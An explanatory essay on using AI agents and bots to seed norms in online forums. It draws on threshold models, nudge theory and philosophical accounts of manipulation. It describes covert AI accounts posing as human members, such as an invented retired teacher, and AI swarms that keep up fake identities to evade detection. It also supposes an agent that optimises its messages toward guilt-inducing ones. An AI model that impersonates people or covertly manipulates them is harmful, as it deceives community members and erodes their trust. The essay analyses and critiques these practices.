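# AI agents that seed norms in human online communities: ethics and effects

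## What it means to seed a norm, and why it might work

Suppose the moderators of a forum for people who repair old film cameras add an account run by a program, which thanks every newcomer for posting and answers the fortieth question about sticky shutters as patiently as the first. They want human members to start doing the same.

Norm seeding is placing accounts in a community so that its members come to treat a chosen behavior as normal or expected. The program on the camera forum is an artificial member, meaning an automated account that posts, comments or votes in a community. Platforms, researchers and moderators have used such accounts, some to curb abuse and others to make an empty site look inhabited.

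Researchers on social change have asked for years how to start a new behavior among a few people so that it reaches a critical mass and then spreads by itself. The Association for Psychological Science's *Scaling Up Change* describes this work as it applies to climate habits. *Prosocial Influence and Opportunistic Conformity in Adolescents and Young Adults*, by Chierchia, Pi-Sunyer and Blakemore, cites a program in schools where influential students publicly endorsed values such as opposition to bullying. Reports of conflict fell by around 25% in a year, relative to control schools. Norm seeding with bots uses software in place of those students, and whether that can work depends on what a norm is and how people come to believe that one exists.

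### What makes something a norm

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's definition of a social norm. People prefer to follow the rule on condition that they believe a large enough part of the group follows it (an empirical expectation), and that a large enough part of the group expects them to follow it and may punish them if they don't (a normative expectation). A widespread habit need not be a norm in this sense. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, and they would go on doing it if they learned that the neighbors had stopped.

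Bicchieri (2014) argues in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* that norms of honesty or fairness consist only of what people collectively believe about one another. She illustrates this by imagining the last person left alive on earth, for whom a broken chair would still exist but these norms would be gone.

So anyone who can change those beliefs can change the norm, and the beliefs rest on little evidence. In *Social change via social norms*, Prentice and Paluck describe hotel guests trying to work out whether people reuse their towels. They look at the piles on the housekeeping cart, perhaps ask a friend who is staying there, and keep revising their guess. *Norm Perception as a Vehicle for Social Change* (2016) reports that people draw on the behavior of individuals, summary information about the group, and signals from institutions, and that the resulting perceptions rarely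 match the actual rates of behavior. An AI agent in a community gives people one more individual to observe. A few dozen agents would also distort summary information, such as vote totals.

Psychologists usually divide norms into descriptive and injunctive, terms that McDonald and Crandall (2015) trace to the psychologist Robert Cialdini. The division matches Bicchieri's two expectations. A descriptive norm is what people believe most members of their group do. On the camera forum, most people attach a photograph of the fault. An injunctive norm is what people believe members of their group approve of. On the same forum, members frown on anyone who mocks a beginner. Approval and behavior don't always match, and everyone might think that newcomers deserve an answer while hardly anyone writes one. But Bicchieri observes that people easily go from thinking something is usual to thinking it is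 right, and a seeder who only sets an example relies on this.

One reason to doubt that norm seeding can work is that it tries to design a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on social norms likens them to a grammar, which emerges from people's interactions without anyone designing it.

### What an artificial member can do

An artificial member can seed a norm in four ways. The first is to model conduct, as the patient answers on the camera forum do. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) reports a much simpler case. Three people and one scripted player repeatedly chose how much money to put into a common pot, and in some groups the script put in everything it had every round. The people saw only the group's total, so they couldn't pick out the script's contributions, which made its example a weak one. The script's strategy made little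 difference to what they gave.

A bot can also object to misconduct by posting a sanctioning reply, which publicly tells someone that what they wrote breaks a norm. McDonald and Crandall note that groups usually respond to deviation by trying to talk the person back into line, and move on to loss of status or exclusion only if the talk fails and the norm matters. A bot can easily do the talking. It can also reward good conduct; the thanks to newcomers are an example. Bicchieri counts praise, status and reputation among the informal sanctions that keep a norm going, alongside shaming and ridicule. Objections and rewards both act on what people think others approve of, whereas modeling acts mainly on what they think others do.

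Finally, an artificial member can set an example of taking part, creating activity that draws others in. This addresses the cold-start problem, which is that nobody joins a community that has no members yet. Reddit's founders dealt with it by posting under invented names themselves.

The kind of program that seeds a norm matters a great deal. A scripted bot follows fixed rules, such as posting a set sentence whenever a certain word appears. An agent built on a language model writes replies to fit the conversation and can remember earlier ones. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar difference in propaganda. Older networks of fake accounts relied on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts, and detectors caught them because the accounts behaved too much alike. Language-model agents can maintain identities over time,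 vary their tone and adapt to how people respond. A well-meaning moderator could use the same abilities. Many of the best-known experiments on norm seeding used scripted bots, so their results may understate what an agent can do now, or miss ways it could go wrong.

Seeding is covert when the accounts pass as ordinary human members and open when they are visibly labeled as automated. Some cases fall in between, such as an account with a disclosure on a profile page that nobody opens. *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change* (Feng, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested open seeding on a small scale. Each of 29 people joined a chat with five openly artificial agents that talked about giving to a children's charity. The average pledge rose from $0.23 to $1.04 when the agents resembled the participant in age, gender, ethnicity and occupation, and from $0.16 to $0.38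 when they did not.

That experiment also shows how easily norm seeding can mix with persuasion. Persuasion tries to change what someone thinks about a matter, such as whether the charity deserves money, while norm seeding tries to change what they think about other people. Feng and colleagues' agents did both, since they argued for donating and also formed a unanimous group, so the rise in pledges can't be attributed to the perceived norm alone. Elsewhere, the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck studies messages from institutions that change what people think is normal even when their personal attitudes stay the same, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Convention Coverage*.

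*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing influence without persuasion. Groups of 24, some of them language-model agents, spent 40 rounds describing an abstract shape to randomly assigned partners, and after each round both partners saw what the other had written. In the group where three quarters of the members were agents, people ended up using the agents' geometric vocabulary ("triangle", "square"), although no agent had argued for anything. Groups led by humans had settled on likenesses, such as a sitting rabbit. What spread, however, was a convention, which everyone gains by following, whereas a norm such as answering beginners' repeated questions takes up the time of those who follow it.

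### One bot and a hundred people

The standard argument that a single account can matter comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. Its running example is a riot, but the model covers any yes-or-no choice that depends on how many others have made it, such as whether to thank newcomers.

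Suppose a forum has 100 members with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, where a threshold is the number of others who must act before that member does. The member at 0 acts unprompted. That is enough for the member at 1, the two of them are enough for the member at 2, and eventually all 100 have joined. A second forum is identical except that the member at 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. There, only the member at 0 acts, because everyone else needs at least two examples. A visitor would call the first forum warm and the second one cold, though 99 of the 100 members have the same thresholds in both.

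Put an artificial member who always acts into the second group. Write N(x) for the number of people whose threshold is x or lower. Without the bot, if h people act now, N(h) people act at the next step. Since N(1) = 1, one person acting leads to one person acting, forever. With the bot everyone sees one more example, so the next step brings N(h + 1) people:

- One person and the bot are acting, which makes two examples. N(2) = 3, so three people act.
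- Three people and the bot make four. N(4) = 5.
- Five people and the bot make six. N(6) = 7, and the count keeps climbing until all 100 people act.

If the bot is then removed, each person still sees 99 others acting. That is enough for even the most reluctant member, so the behavior persists, but with no margin. If people can quit as well as join, one departure leaves the member who needs 99 companions with only 98. That member stops, and others can then stop in turn.

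The result also depends on how much weight people give the bot. In Granovetter's model, some people can count for more than others. Someone who will join only if half of a crowd of 100 is acting stays out when 48 are. But if 20 of the crowd are friends who each count double, and 15 of them are among the 48, the same person perceives 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. A label could instead lead people to count the bot as half a person. The two members with a threshold of 2 would then see one and a half examples, and the cascade would never start. Any discount would have that effect in this example, although two labeled bots at half weight would make up the difference. People do seem to apply some discount. Participants in Chen and colleagues' study were less willing to adopt a description from a partner they took to be an AI, except in the group where agents were the large majority.

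Granovetter considers groups of 100 drawn at random from a large population in which every threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common. About 37% of the groups will contain nobody who acts unprompted, and another 14% will have one such person but nobody who would join after seeing one person act. Chance alone therefore leaves over half the groups with zero or one person acting. Adding a single artificial member who acts would help the behavior spread in some of those groups, but others have wider gaps between thresholds and would need more than one.

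The simulations by Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, make the bot look less necessary. They let simulated people make mistakes, acting a little before their threshold was met or failing to act after it was, with an average error rate of 3%. In groups of 100 with an average threshold of 25, strict thresholds produced a near-complete cascade about a quarter of the time. With mistakes added, the groups converged on full participation, because eventually someone acted early and prompted others to join. Groups of ten stayed unpredictable. This suggests that a large community already leaning toward a behavior may only need time, while an extra account could determine the outcome in a small or new one.

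The model assumes that everyone sees everyone else, which isn't true of any forum with more than a few threads, and that thresholds stay fixed while the process runs. The simple version also assumes that nobody who joins ever leaves, and that extra participants never put anyone off, though forty thank-you notes under every first post might. When Granovetter's co-workers simulated crowds whose members gave friends extra weight, even the unbroken sequence of thresholds from 0 to 99 usually ended with one person acting. The result of 100 out of 100 is best read as proof that one account *can* tip a group. How often that happens has to be measured by experiment, including the experiments on committed minorities, who stick to one choice whatever the rest do.

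A cascade can also occur without a norm, because a threshold describes a person's behavior and implies nothing about what they think is right. Granovetter's example is delinquent boys who stole cars because the others did, though most of them did not think it right or particularly want to. A forum could likewise fill up with thanks that nobody means. For a norm in Bicchieri's sense, members must also come to believe that the others approve, and seeing many people do something does not guarantee that belief. Her definition leaves room for thresholds, since people differ in how many followers they consider enough, but praise and objections bear most directly on approval.

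Moderators who accepted the arithmetic without question would have a reason to leave the label off. They might also sincerely believe that members would be glad of the result. Would they be guiding the community or manipulating it?

One view is that seeding a norm is guidance, because every good community owes its tone to someone who set an example, and a program may set one too if the conduct is worth copying. A second view is that it is manipulation, because an artificial example gives people false evidence about what their fellow members do and approve of. Schroeder and colleagues hold that ethical limits on deception and impersonation apply even to those with social aims. A third view is that artificial members are legitimate when they disclose what they are and the community has agreed to them. *Botender* (2025) takes this approach further with a system that lets members design their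 own bots together.

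## The case for guiding a community by example

Designers of online communities recommended using good examples, and even simulated members, before language models could write a convincing post. Their standard handbook, Robert Kraut and Paul Resnick's *Building Successful Online Communities* (2012), uses psychology and economics to predict the effects of particular design choices. It gives its advice as short claims, which *OC Kraut Design Claims* lists by chapter. One claim is that publicly displaying examples of appropriate behavior shows members how to act and makes them more likely to act that way. Reagle's course notes, *Regulation and Prosocial Norms*, give Wikipedia's featured articles as an example. Another claim is that displaying many examples of bad behavior on a site will lead members to think it is common.

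According to the handbook's chapter on newcomers, people are more likely to stay and will contribute more if existing members are friendly to them soon after they join. These friendly interactions are more frequent when particular members are responsible for them. Assigning members to be friendly to newcomers was therefore standard advice before anyone thought of using an AI agent for it.

Many communities never have enough members for this to matter. In *Evidence-based social design*, a draft of the handbook's introduction, Resnick and Kraut looked at 2,872 groups with "support" in their names on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Half had fewer than 30 people posting in 2004, and a quarter had fewer than six. In the handbook's chapter on new communities, Resnick, Konstan and Chen suggest that staff take part and answer questions when nobody else will. The community should need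 them less as it grows. They also claim that bots simulating other participants can help attract people to a site that doesn't yet work as a community. HCL's guide for community managers, *Starting a new online community* (2012), includes this among its practical tips. Forum owners have since thought of using language models. The support site for the forum software Discourse lists a January 2024 discussion titled *AI sockpuppet accounts to jumpstart my community?* beside *Thoughts around simulating topics?* (Moin, 2025).

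The handbook's claim about bots is a prediction about what works, and Resnick and Kraut leave readers to judge which goals are worth designing for. The same chapter recommends displaying participation and growth figures only if the activity and growth are real, but it sets no such condition for the bots.

Solomon and Wash (2012), in *Bootstrapping Wikis*, tested seeding with ready-made text instead of bots. They asked 96 students to spend at least 20 minutes adding to a wiki about university courses, in return for a little extra credit. Each student got a separate copy, which was blank or already contained facts, opinions or empty headings. The students tended to add the kind of content they saw. Among those who saw opinions, the share of sentences containing facts was 26 percentage points lower than among those who saw facts, after adjusting for how much they wrote. But students with a blank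 wiki wrote more, averaging 19.7 sentences against 10.0 for the rest. Some of that gap may be due to reading time, since a blank wiki has nothing to read. The experiment supports seeding as a way to steer what people contribute, but not as a way to make them contribute more.

### No community starts out neutral

Some of Resnick and Kraut's students thought it immoral to design a community to change how its members behave. Resnick and Kraut reply that every design influences members, even one that nobody has thought about, so no design is neutral. They credit the argument to the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

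Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, imagine a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could put the dishes that are best for them first, choose the order at random, or try to make everyone as obese as possible. She could also try to give people what they would have chosen anyway, but if their choices depend on the order, there may be nothing they would have chosen regardless of it.

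On a forum for repairing old film cameras, some post has to appear at the top of the page. If it's always the newest, the people who post most will set the tone, and if it's the one with the most votes, early voters will have an outsized say. The first dozen members, whom nobody elected, will also have shown everyone else how to treat a beginner. Moderators who refuse on principle to influence the tone leave it to these people and the ranking software.

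Norms that emerge by themselves also steer people, and they can be cruel even though nobody designed them. Sunstein (2015), in *Nudging and Choice Architecture*, counts customs, traditions and spontaneous orders among the things that steer people.

Resnick and Kraut consider it part of the designer's task to shape what people expect of one another when many would join a community only if others did. If people expect others to join, they can make that expectation true by joining themselves. Sunstein (2016), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, discusses a similar argument by Michiru Nagatsu, who suggests that the anti-littering campaign "Don't Mess with Texas" may have worked by leading Texans to expect other Texans to stop littering. Someone who stops littering for that reason is still using their own judgment, as is a forum member who stays polite because everyone else seems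 to.

A defender of covert seeding can go further and argue that it corrects a false impression. When a few angry members write most of a forum's posts, the forum looks angrier than its membership is. Accounts posing as calm members would be fake evidence, but they would give people a more accurate view of their fellow members. If labeling the accounts made members discount their example, moderators would have to choose between being open about the accounts and reducing the abuse. Anyone the abuse was driving away might prefer that the moderators reduce it, even covertly.

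That is a serious argument, but it assumes the moderators know that the silent members are calm. If they do know this, say from a survey, they can publish the result. The handbook itself claims that in large communities, statistics showing how common good behavior is will produce more of it. Posting the rules can also help. *Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation Through Social Norms* describes an experiment in an online science community with 13 million subscribers, where displaying the rules in randomly chosen discussions raised newcomers' compliance by more than 8 percentage points and their participation by 70% on average. Covert seeding would need to achieve something these open methods can't.

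The argument from neutrality also applies less easily to artificial members than to page layouts. A cafeteria has to put some dish at the front of the line, but it doesn't have to hire actors to sit among the customers and pretend to enjoy the salad. Defenders can correctly answer that leaving the actors out is also a decision with foreseeable results. But they are then justifying the actors by their results, and can no longer claim that some form of them was unavoidable.

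### Whose good is it for?

Sunstein and Thaler call their position libertarian paternalism. It is paternalistic because it tries to influence people's choices to make them better off, and libertarian because they remain free to choose otherwise. In one of their examples, an employer dramatically increased enrollment in a retirement plan by enrolling workers unless they opted out. Thaler and Sunstein later called this kind of influence a nudge. In his 2016 reply to critics, Sunstein defines a nudge as a way of steering people, such as a reminder, that lets them go their own way and doesn't rely on significant material incentives such as fines.

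Paternalism is soft if it leaves the choice open and hard if it blocks the choice or penalizes it heavily. Suppose the moderators of a forum for insomniacs want members to stop posting at three in the morning so that they sleep better. Artificial members who say good night at eleven are a soft influence, because anyone can ignore them. If the same accounts vote down every late post until nobody can see it, the influence is close to hard. Replies telling people off for being awake fall between the two. They might pass as a nudge because they carry no material penalty, but they also hurt people by disapproving of them in public.

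The philosopher Joel Feinberg used "soft" differently, to mean interfering only when a person's choice is uninformed or not really voluntary. The usual example is stopping someone who is about to cross a bridge without knowing that it's unsafe. Covert seeding is hard to defend as soft in this sense, since it leaves members less informed about who is around them.

Paternalism can also be about means or ends. Sunstein's favorite nudge is the GPS, which finds a route to a destination the driver has chosen. Most people on the insomnia forum presumably want to sleep, so the early good nights help them with the means. But if a member values company at three in the morning more than sleep, the moderators are overriding that member's ends. Norm seeding easily does both at once, because everyone on the forum sees the same example.

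Steering someone away from insulting a beginner isn't paternalism, soft or hard, because it protects the beginner rather than the person being steered. Sunstein separates nudges that help the chooser from nudges that reduce harm to others, and Sunstein and Thaler suggest calling influence on behalf of vulnerable third parties "libertarian benevolence". So the complaint that seeders treat adults like children has force against saying good night early, but very little against setting an example of courtesy.

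Encouraging people to post more often is paternalism if the moderators do it for those people's own good, for instance to make them less lonely. If the aim is to sell more advertising, it is neither paternalism nor protection of anyone, and it needs a different justification. Moderators can also have mixed motives, since one member's answer about a sticky shutter helps everyone who later searches for it.

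A post doesn't harm others merely because the majority would rather not see it. Moderators who dislike gloomy posts on a grief forum, for example, haven't shown that the posts injure anyone. Sunstein makes a related point against Francesco Guala and Luigi Mittone, who argue that citizens may nudge people whom they would otherwise feel obliged to rescue later. He replies that the same reasoning would let citizens nudge a woman out of becoming a poet, because she might end up poor, or out of an unpopular religion.

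Sunstein accepts that preventing harm to others may justify outright mandates. If insults do real harm, a moderator can therefore ban them and enforce the ban in public, and needs some other reason to use examples instead. One decent reason is that examples are gentler and let a rude member improve without publicly backing down. According to the handbook, people comply more when they can correct themselves without losing face. This supports using examples, but not hiding where they come from.

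### When the guide is wrong, or too helpful

The designer's idea of good conduct may be partisan or commercial. Resnick and Kraut use "good behavior" to mean behavior that is good by the goals of the designer, "whoever that may be". Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2018) note that communities also disagree, since one may celebrate conduct that another considers harmful, and name the /b/ section of the message board 4chan as an example. An operator who seeds courtesy in a political forum might treat calling a politician a liar as discourteous, which would protect politicians.

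Sunstein denies having assumed that designers mean well. He says the danger that they are ignorant, self-interested or venal is a central reason to prefer nudges to mandates, because people can reject a nudge. That argument works much less well for covert seeding than for a retirement plan with an opt-out form, since a member who sees forty courteous people doesn't know there is a nudge to reject. Sunstein writes in a 2015 essay that a convincing objection to a nudge is less likely when it has legitimate ends, is fully transparent and is open to public scrutiny. He leaves ample room to object to well-meant manipulation, certainly where people haven't consented. Libertarian paternalism therefore supports open seeding fairly well, but covert seeding needs a different defense.

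The general popularity of nudges doesn't justify it either. In a survey of 952 Swedes and Americans by William Hagman and colleagues, which Sunstein discusses, more than 80% in each country accepted letters meant to give tax evaders a bad conscience, but respondents weren't judging the use of invented taxpayers. Fewer than half of the Americans accepted automatic enrollment as organ donors, and fewer than half accepted a climate fee added to air fares unless the traveler removed it. Sunstein guesses that people object when designers use their inattention against them.

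Another objection is that members may lose practice in setting their own norms. If a program always welcomes the newcomer and always speaks up about the insult, nobody else has to learn how. Robert Lepenies and Magdalena Malecka similarly argue that government nudging deprives a society of the ability to legislate for itself. Sunstein thinks they exaggerate, and points out that citizens can see and argue about cigarette warnings and fuel economy labels. Labeled bots could be defended the same way. Still, the objection has some practical weight. According to the handbook, people comply more with rules they have had a say in, and Solomon and Wash's students wrote less when someone had already started for them. One remedy is to apply the handbook's approach for staff to the bot, so that it answers only if no human has done so after, say, a day. It is unclear whether members would then step forward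 or just wait for the bot.

The libertarian part of libertarian paternalism also requires that people can leave easily. Resnick and Kraut say that leaving an online community is easier than leaving a job or a church, because alternatives are easy to find. But the handbook also explains how to make leaving harder, and claims that members become more committed if they can't easily take their assets elsewhere or have had to invest in things that are worthless outside the community. Someone who has spent ten years making friends and building a reputation on the camera forum is therefore unlikely to leave just because they dislike its tone.

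Defenders can reply that members needn't leave, since at first they can stay and ignore the example. But if the seeding works, the behavior becomes a norm, and human members then enforce it against those who ignore it. A norm therefore gets harder to ignore as it spreads, unlike a default setting, which is just as easy to change after a million people have accepted it.

### One manager or a thousand accounts

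Communities have long had people whose job is to set the tone. The WELL, an early online community, developed a manual with its discussion hosts that grew into its *Online Moderator Guidelines and Community-Building Tips*. Companies pay community managers to do similar work, and few people would call a manager manipulative for being deliberately patient. Defenders argue that if a human host may be paid to set an example, a program may set one too. Seering and colleagues (2019) argue that designers have neglected chatbots that could take a meaningful part in a group.

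The comparison with a community manager mostly holds for a single labeled account. Members know who the manager is and what the job involves, and they can complain to her or her employer. A labeled bot with a named operator gives them much the same information and someone to complain to. A covert bot is more like a manager who poses as a satisfied customer under an invented name, a practice people objected to before bots existed.

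A manager who spends part of an afternoon answering the fortieth question about shutters shows that at least one person can keep up that standard. A program's patience takes almost no effort, so it gives no evidence that a human could do the same. Its thanks may also count for less, because according to the handbook, feedback motivates people only when they think it is sincere.

The number of accounts changes the comparison much more. On a forum with 100 members, a manager adds one voice, and members who know her job can discount it. An operator who adds 300 accounts controls three quarters of the voices. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people took up the agents' vocabulary when agents made up that proportion of the group. The operator can also run the same accounts on a thousand other forums. A human host's mistaken idea of courtesy spoils one community, but an operator's mistake would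 reach all of them, including those with good reasons to be different.

The argument from neutrality looks weaker at this scale. It was first applied to moderators, who leave the tone to the first posters and the loudest members if they don't set it themselves. Each of these people has limited time to post. Members can outnumber a manager who sets a bad example, but a hundred people can't outnumber 300 accounts, and they won't know they need to if the accounts are covert.

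## The case that artificial examples are manipulation

Suppose the moderators of the camera-repair forum add a language-model agent that thanks members for helping and answers beginners patiently. In one version, it posts as Marta, a retired teacher who collects rangefinders. In the other, which is equally kind, it posts as Forum Helper, with no life story and a visible note that it is automated.

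Anyone who objects to Marta but not to Forum Helper needs to say what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most theories by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Nearly everyone distinguishes it from rational persuasion, which offers people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative.

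### Influence that people can't see

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. An influence is hidden if people aren't conscious of it, or if they fail to notice it because it defeats assumptions they can usually rely on. Manipulation typically works by exploiting a weakness in how people decide. One of their examples is telling people what their friends believe in the hope that they will come to believe it too. A companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, includes exploiting such weaknesses in its definition of online manipulation, but in the longer article hiddenness is the only strictly necessary condition.

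Everyone on the forum can read Marta's posts, but members can't see that someone put her there to change how they behave. They assume that the other members are people speaking for themselves. Susser and colleagues think we are entitled to such assumptions, and say that people ought to be able to assume they don't live on the set of *The Truman Show*, a film about a man whose neighbors are all actors. The moderators have manipulated any members who copy Marta without knowing what she is. On this account manipulation has to succeed, so they have manipulated nobody if nobody copies her. They have still engaged in what Susser and colleagues call a manipulative practice, a strategy that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation.

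Marta's kindness doesn't change this verdict. Susser and colleagues imagine someone who loves martinis, worries about gaining weight and plans an evening of drinking against their own better judgment. Friends secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where this person will see them, and the person stays sober. Susser and colleagues call this manipulation, even though the friends meant well and the person agrees that not drinking was the better choice.

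Forum Helper passes their test more easily. Members know that a program is thanking people, can guess why the moderators added it, and can decide how much its example should count. But they can know the account is automated without knowing its real purpose. Susser and colleagues give the example of graphic warnings on cigarette packs, whose purpose smokers can easily work out. If it turned out that the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to require the warnings so that smokers would take up drinking, the influence would have been hidden all along. Similarly, if Forum Helper's real purpose is to keep people on the site for advertisers, the influence is hidden even though the account is labeled "automated".

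A human member may answer beginners patiently in the hope that others will copy her, and never mention that hope. The definition would make her a manipulator, which is absurd. Susser and colleagues could reply that everyone knows people set examples for one another, so her undisclosed purpose does not defeat any reliable assumption.

*Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018) quotes a 2010 essay in which Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch raise a related worry about nudges. They take autonomy to be the control people have over their own evaluations and deliberation. If subliminal messages worked and the government flashed "Brush your teeth!" during prime-time television, nobody would lose any options, but Hausman and Welch think this might threaten liberty, in a broad sense, more than fining drivers who don't wear seat belts. The driver at least decides to put the belt on. By the same reasoning,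 a forum that openly bans insults and suspends offenders may respect its members more than one that surrounds them with twenty Martas, although the ban looks harsher.

Hausman and Welch accept that shaping people's choices must be permissible where it can't be avoided, but they add that deliberate shaping still imposes one person's will on another, even if chance would have influenced the choice just as strongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry illustrates this with a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

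### Faulty beliefs and misplaced feelings

Robert Noggle (1996) defines manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of their ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Marta leads members to believe falsely that she is a person. She may also make them feel grateful to somebody who doesn't exist, or guilty that a patient old teacher might have seen them being curt with a beginner.

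Forum Helper creates no such false belief, but a label may not prevent misplaced emotion. *Counterfeit digital persons* (Schliesser, 2023) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thinks that people, including experts, find it almost impossible not to treat anything that talks sensibly as a person. An agent that writes "thanks, that fixed the problem for the person who asked" takes little advantage of this tendency, but one that tells a member how much it has missed him invites affection that it may have no way to return, even if it is labelled. On Noggle's account, the wording of the posts matters as well as the label.

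Philosophers who see manipulation as trickery disagree about whose standards determine what counts as faulty. Noggle argued in 1996 that the influencer's own standards do. This view partly supports the defense that covert accounts correct a false impression that a forum is angry. Moderators who sincerely believe that the silent majority is courteous are trying to spread a belief they think is true, so in that respect they aren't manipulating anyone. But they also lead people to believe that Marta is a teacher, which they know is false. Jason Hanna and others prefer an objective standard, under which the moderators' sincerity is irrelevant and what matters is whether the silent members really are courteous.

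Defining manipulation as trickery doesn't easily account for peer pressure, which can be manipulative without deceiving anyone. Noggle's more recent Mistake Account (2025) tries to cover it by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, such as adopting a false belief or acting against one's own better judgment. Someone who thinks thank-you notes are clutter, but writes one because it has become embarrassing not to, might be making the second kind of mistake. Even labeled accounts could in principle induce that mistake, especially once human members have joined in. But critics doubt that pressure generally works by inducing mistakes, and giving in to avoid embarrassment is often sensible.

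### Twelve people out of forty

The false belief that matters most for norm seeding is about how members of the community behave. Suppose 40 people post on the camera forum and 12 of them (30%) thank those who help them. The moderators then add 20 artificial members who always do. A reader now sees 32 of 60 posters (53%) giving thanks and concludes that most members do, although 70% of the human posters still don't. Seventeen artificial members would have been enough to create an apparent majority, since 29 of 57 posters would then give thanks.

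The 20 accounts can mislead a reader without stating anything false about the forum, because the reader does a sensible sum with bad data. If all 20 carry labels, the reader can subtract them from both numbers and get back to the true figure of 12 of 40, or 30%. If only half carry labels, the corrected figure is 22 of 50, or 44%. Even with labels, a reader skimming a thread may not bother to make the correction.

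A defender of covert seeding can reply that the belief may come true. Suppose nine members are willing to thank people as long as most others do. They see 53% of accounts giving thanks, so they start too. Now 21 of the 40 people (52.5%) give thanks, so most members really do it, and the moderators can delete the artificial accounts. Many honest projects, including new communities, begin in a similar way.

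But the nine members wrongly thought they had evidence of what other people were already doing. An employer who hires someone because of a forged reference has still relied on a forgery, even if the applicant turns out to be excellent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Massimo Renzo thinks that people can manipulate someone into doing what that person has reason to do, if they get the person to do it for the wrong reason. In this case, each of the nine may have had good reasons to thank people, but they did it because they falsely believed that a majority already did.

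Members who arrive later and see 21 of 40 people giving thanks have real evidence, so time does limit the damage. The reply also depends on the seeding having worked. If only four members had responded, 16 of 40 would now be giving thanks, and the belief would still be false. Those four would be keeping up a practice on terms they never accepted. The moderators can't know beforehand whether the seeding will work, and the members are harmed if the moderators guess wrong. An organizer who asks people to join in, saying it will work if enough of them do, is also trying to make an expectation come true, but everyone can see that it hasn't come true yet.

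### Not caring whether people see the reasons

Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation needn't be hidden. In an example he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. He tells her again and again how sick with fear her parents will be, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. She may know exactly what he is doing. Susser and colleagues would say that she gave in to a bad reason or that he coerced her, but Klenk thinks he plainly manipulated her.

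Klenk also argues that if manipulation has to stay hidden, whether someone was manipulated depends on how observant they are. Suppose one member notices that Marta always replies within forty seconds, day or night, and works out that she is an AI. The moderators treated that member the same as everyone else, but on this view they manipulated only the others. Klenk worries that this invites people to blame victims for failing to notice. Susser and colleagues can answer part of the objection by judging the practice itself rather than whether it succeeds in each case.

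On Klenk's account, people act manipulatively if they try to get someone to do, think or feel something by a method they chose without caring whether it reveals that person's reasons for doing so. Klenk first called this carelessness. *Rethinking Manipulation*, a later essay, replaces the word with "indifference" because "carelessness" suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many of them plan with great care. One test for indifference is whether the influencers would have used the same method even if it had revealed no reasons.

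Moderators would fail this test if they chose twenty covert accounts because an apparent majority gets people to act. They would also fail it with Forum Helper, despite its label, if they chose its cheerful messages only because those produced the most thank-you notes in a trial. They would pass if they had it report what came of the advice, for instance that the shutter now fires and the owner has finished a roll of film, so that members could see why thanks are deserved.

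The test becomes harder to apply when an agent chooses its own methods. Suppose the moderators tell it to increase the number of thanks, and it tries different messages and keeps those that work. It might settle on messages that make people feel mildly guilty, though nobody intended that. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry discusses several possible responses to such systems, one of which is to call the system manipulative because its designers didn't take enough care to prevent manipulation, even if they never intended any.

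Klenk is also more lenient than Susser and colleagues toward one kind of covert agent. Suppose Marta's posts explain that helpers drift away when nobody thanks them, and the moderators wrote her that way because the explanation is true and members hadn't thought of it. Those posts do reveal reasons. A critic could answer that the disguise is also part of the method, and that a false name reveals no reasons. That seems right if the moderators count on members trusting a fellow hobbyist, and it is hard to see why else they would disguise her.

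### Counterfeit people

Dennett's objection to Marta applies whatever she does to any particular member. In *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (2023), an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argues that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and that fake people will undermine it by distracting and confusing voters and playing on their fears. He compares them with counterfeit money, which societies punished severely because it weakened the trust they relied on. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes his demand that the law forbid both making counterfeit people and passing them on. He thinks they would do enormous damage to human trust even if people learned reliable ways to detect them.

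The argument about trust applies to Marta too, even though she doesn't exploit anyone's fears and a camera forum isn't an election. Suppose members learn that 20 of the forum's 60 posters are artificial, but not which ones. Of the 32 posters who give thanks, 20 are artificial, so if they all post equally often, a thank-you note is more likely to come from a program than from a person. Members would then give less credit to the 12 people who had been sincerely thanking others all along.

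Schliesser, also a philosopher, doubts the comparison with money. He thinks counterfeiting mainly hurt rulers, who wanted control of the currency, and that in many periods it helped trade when gold and silver coins were scarce. He takes the danger of fake people seriously, but warns that fear of deception can lead societies to overreact with surveillance that itself destroys trust. A forum that demanded identity documents from everyone to keep Marta out might well lose more than it gained. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions suggests that some of the alarm comes from highly educated people who see the technology threatening their privileges, though it grants that some concerns are legitimate.

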